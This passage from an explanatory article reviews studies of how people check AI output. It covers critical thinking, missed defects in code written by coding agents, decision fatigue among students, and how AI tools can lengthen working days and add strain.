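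Respondents said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence that the AI could do the task, on a five-point scale, was associated with half the odds of thinking critically. For example, someone with a 60% chance of thinking critically about a task would have a 43% chance if they were one point more confident in the AI and otherwise the same. Each extra point of confidence in respondents' own ability to do the task was associated with about 30% higher odds.

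Lee and colleagues say that their analysis does not establish causation. Easy tasks could both raise confidence in the AI and require little thought, and the analysis did not measure difficulty. Lower reported effort could also mean that people did the same thinking more easily, handed it to the AI, or did less of it. Some respondents confused less effort overall with less effort to think critically, often when they were happy with the answer.

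ITPro's article nevertheless says the study found that frequent users' cognitive function had "atrophied". Lee and colleagues used that word when describing Bainbridge's older argument about automation, and they did not test anyone's cognitive function.

When people explained why they had not thought critically, 83 mentioned trusting or relying on the AI, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 said they lacked time. One sales representative risked losing the job by missing a daily quota.

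### Lapses that people notice later

*Looks Fine to Me* interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they decided how closely to check AI output based on the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use AI output directly for important work, and another accepted lower quality when rushing. This resembles the calculation in the delegation model, though interviews cannot show whether people weigh these factors correctly.

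Some knew that they were skipping checks, and one called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. But another said that when really busy, they might not realise they had stopped thinking. A third noticed only after the AI cited an article that did not exist, and then started verifying again. Reviewers can describe such a lapse only if they discover it, so interviews probably underrepresent undetected errors. People described both deliberate trust and unnoticed lapses, so these accounts fit either explanation of the rising approval rates in code review.

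The researchers then tested how well people judge their own checking. They gave each of 36 people six short programming tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a defect. One billing function, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. In 34 of the 43 cases they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They went beyond the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but many of the extra checks, such as rerunning the supplied example, could not have exposed the defect.

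Ratings of thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one hidden defect but missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on the task where they fixed the defect. People who generally rated themselves higher did not check more, so the ratings were not useful for comparing one person with another. An employer might still find it informative when a reviewer reports being less thorough than usual. However, people gave these ratings after each task, so finding a defect may itself have made them feel thorough.

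A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with an obvious error, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers treat the result as suggestive.

### Decision fatigue among students

If tired people check less, those who report more fatigue should accept more AI output unchanged. Zuin and Donadel (2026), in *From Critical Thinking to Passive Acceptance*, looked for this pattern among 383 Italian university students recruited through social media and WhatsApp groups. The 332 who had recently used generative AI for their studies rated how often, in six activities, they used its output without substantial changes, from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always").

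All the students also completed two questionnaires. One had 11 statements about critical thinking, such as usually checking the credibility of a source. The other had nine about decision fatigue, such as finding it hard to take in information and use it to make decisions.

Decision fatigue alone did not predict acceptance of AI output in any of the six activities, but it did seem to change how critical thinking was related to acceptance. When students used AI to revise their writing, those with higher critical-thinking scores gave lower ratings for using the output unchanged if their fatigue was low, but higher ratings if their fatigue was high. In both groups, a ten-point difference in critical-thinking score corresponded to a difference of about 0.7 points in the rating.

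Zuin and Donadel ran this test once for each activity, which raises the risk of a chance result. The interaction remained significant after their strictest correction for text revision and for getting feedback, but not for searching or creating quizzes. It was not significant for generating ideas or text. The full models explained only about 6% to 9% of the differences between students in the activities where they had any predictive value.

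The researchers conclude that fatigue weakens the protection critical thinking gives. That would explain why the relationship disappeared, but not why it reversed for text revision. The measure may be part of the problem, because a student can check every correction, agree with all of them and change nothing. Lee and colleagues make the same point about people who reuse AI output without editing it.

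The survey also measured fatigue only once and asked about AI use over three months, so it cannot show whether the same student accepts more AI output when tired than when rested. It is weak evidence that fatigue undermines checking, and it does not support the idea that tired students accept more AI output of every kind.

### Work that expands to fill the time saved

A University of California, Berkeley study suggests how tools that save effort could still leave people tired. Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student, spent eight months observing a US technology company of 200 people. She and Aruna Ranganathan also drew on more than 40 interviews across engineering, product, design, research and operations (Fortune, 2026). The company offered all staff AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them (ITPro).

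In an interview with Laura Counts of Berkeley's Haas business school, Ye described three changes. People took on work that previously someone else would have done or nobody would have attempted. They sent prompts during lunch or in the evening, so they were working during what used to be pauses. They also worked on several tasks at once, sometimes with AI agents running in the background during meetings.

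Ye worries that extra work can become the new standard and push people to do still more. She also warns that constant switching and too little recovery can impair judgement. These risks are plausible, but observation and interviews at one company cannot show how common they are. They also don't show what would have happened there without AI, since a growing company may get busier anyway.

Some broader evidence suggests that working days are getting longer. In the working paper *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues link AI to less leisure, mainly less time spent socialising. They attribute this to higher productivity and better monitoring by employers, and argue that AI may make overwork worse.

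### Easier tasks and tiring days

Lee and colleagues' respondents mostly said that AI made thinking easier, while some respondents to BCG's survey said that it exhausted them. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since 86% of the AI users in BCG's survey did not report brain fry. Many people may find AI helpful without feeling drained by it. But Ye heard both accounts from employees of the same company, so differences between people cannot be the whole explanation.

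The two feelings may refer to different lengths of time. Ye's interviewees described momentum when they talked about individual moments of prompting and experimenting. When they looked back on their work as a whole, they sometimes said they felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Total effort can rise even when every task gets easier. If a task takes 10 units of effort by hand and 6 with AI, someone who goes from 10 tasks a day to 18 uses 108 units instead of 100. The BCG survey gives this explanation some support, because workers who said AI had increased their workload also reported more strain.

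The feelings may also come from different tasks. Drafting a routine email with AI can be a relief, while supervising several agents is demanding. *AI promises to free workers from grunt work* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports psychologists' argument that mindless tasks let the brain recover. If so, a benefits officer who no longer fills in addresses and spends all day on disputed cases could be glad to lose the dull work and still go home more tired. That would fit BCG's finding of lower burnout without lower mental fatigue, though the survey did not test whether routine tasks help people recover.

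Neither feeling directly measures mental load. *Feeling mentally drained does not always show up physically, study suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes 50 young adults who took a reaction test. Their ratings of how draining they found it had no reliable relationship to the rise in their skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal.

Researchers could separate the explanations by asking the same workers for ratings after each task and at the end of the day, while software counted the tasks and recorded their type. If the amount of work is the problem, people should be most tired on days with the most tasks, however easy each one felt. If supervision is the problem, they should be most tired on days with the most supervising, even when the number of tasks stays the same. An employer would limit the number of tasks in the first case and leave some routine work for people to do in the second.
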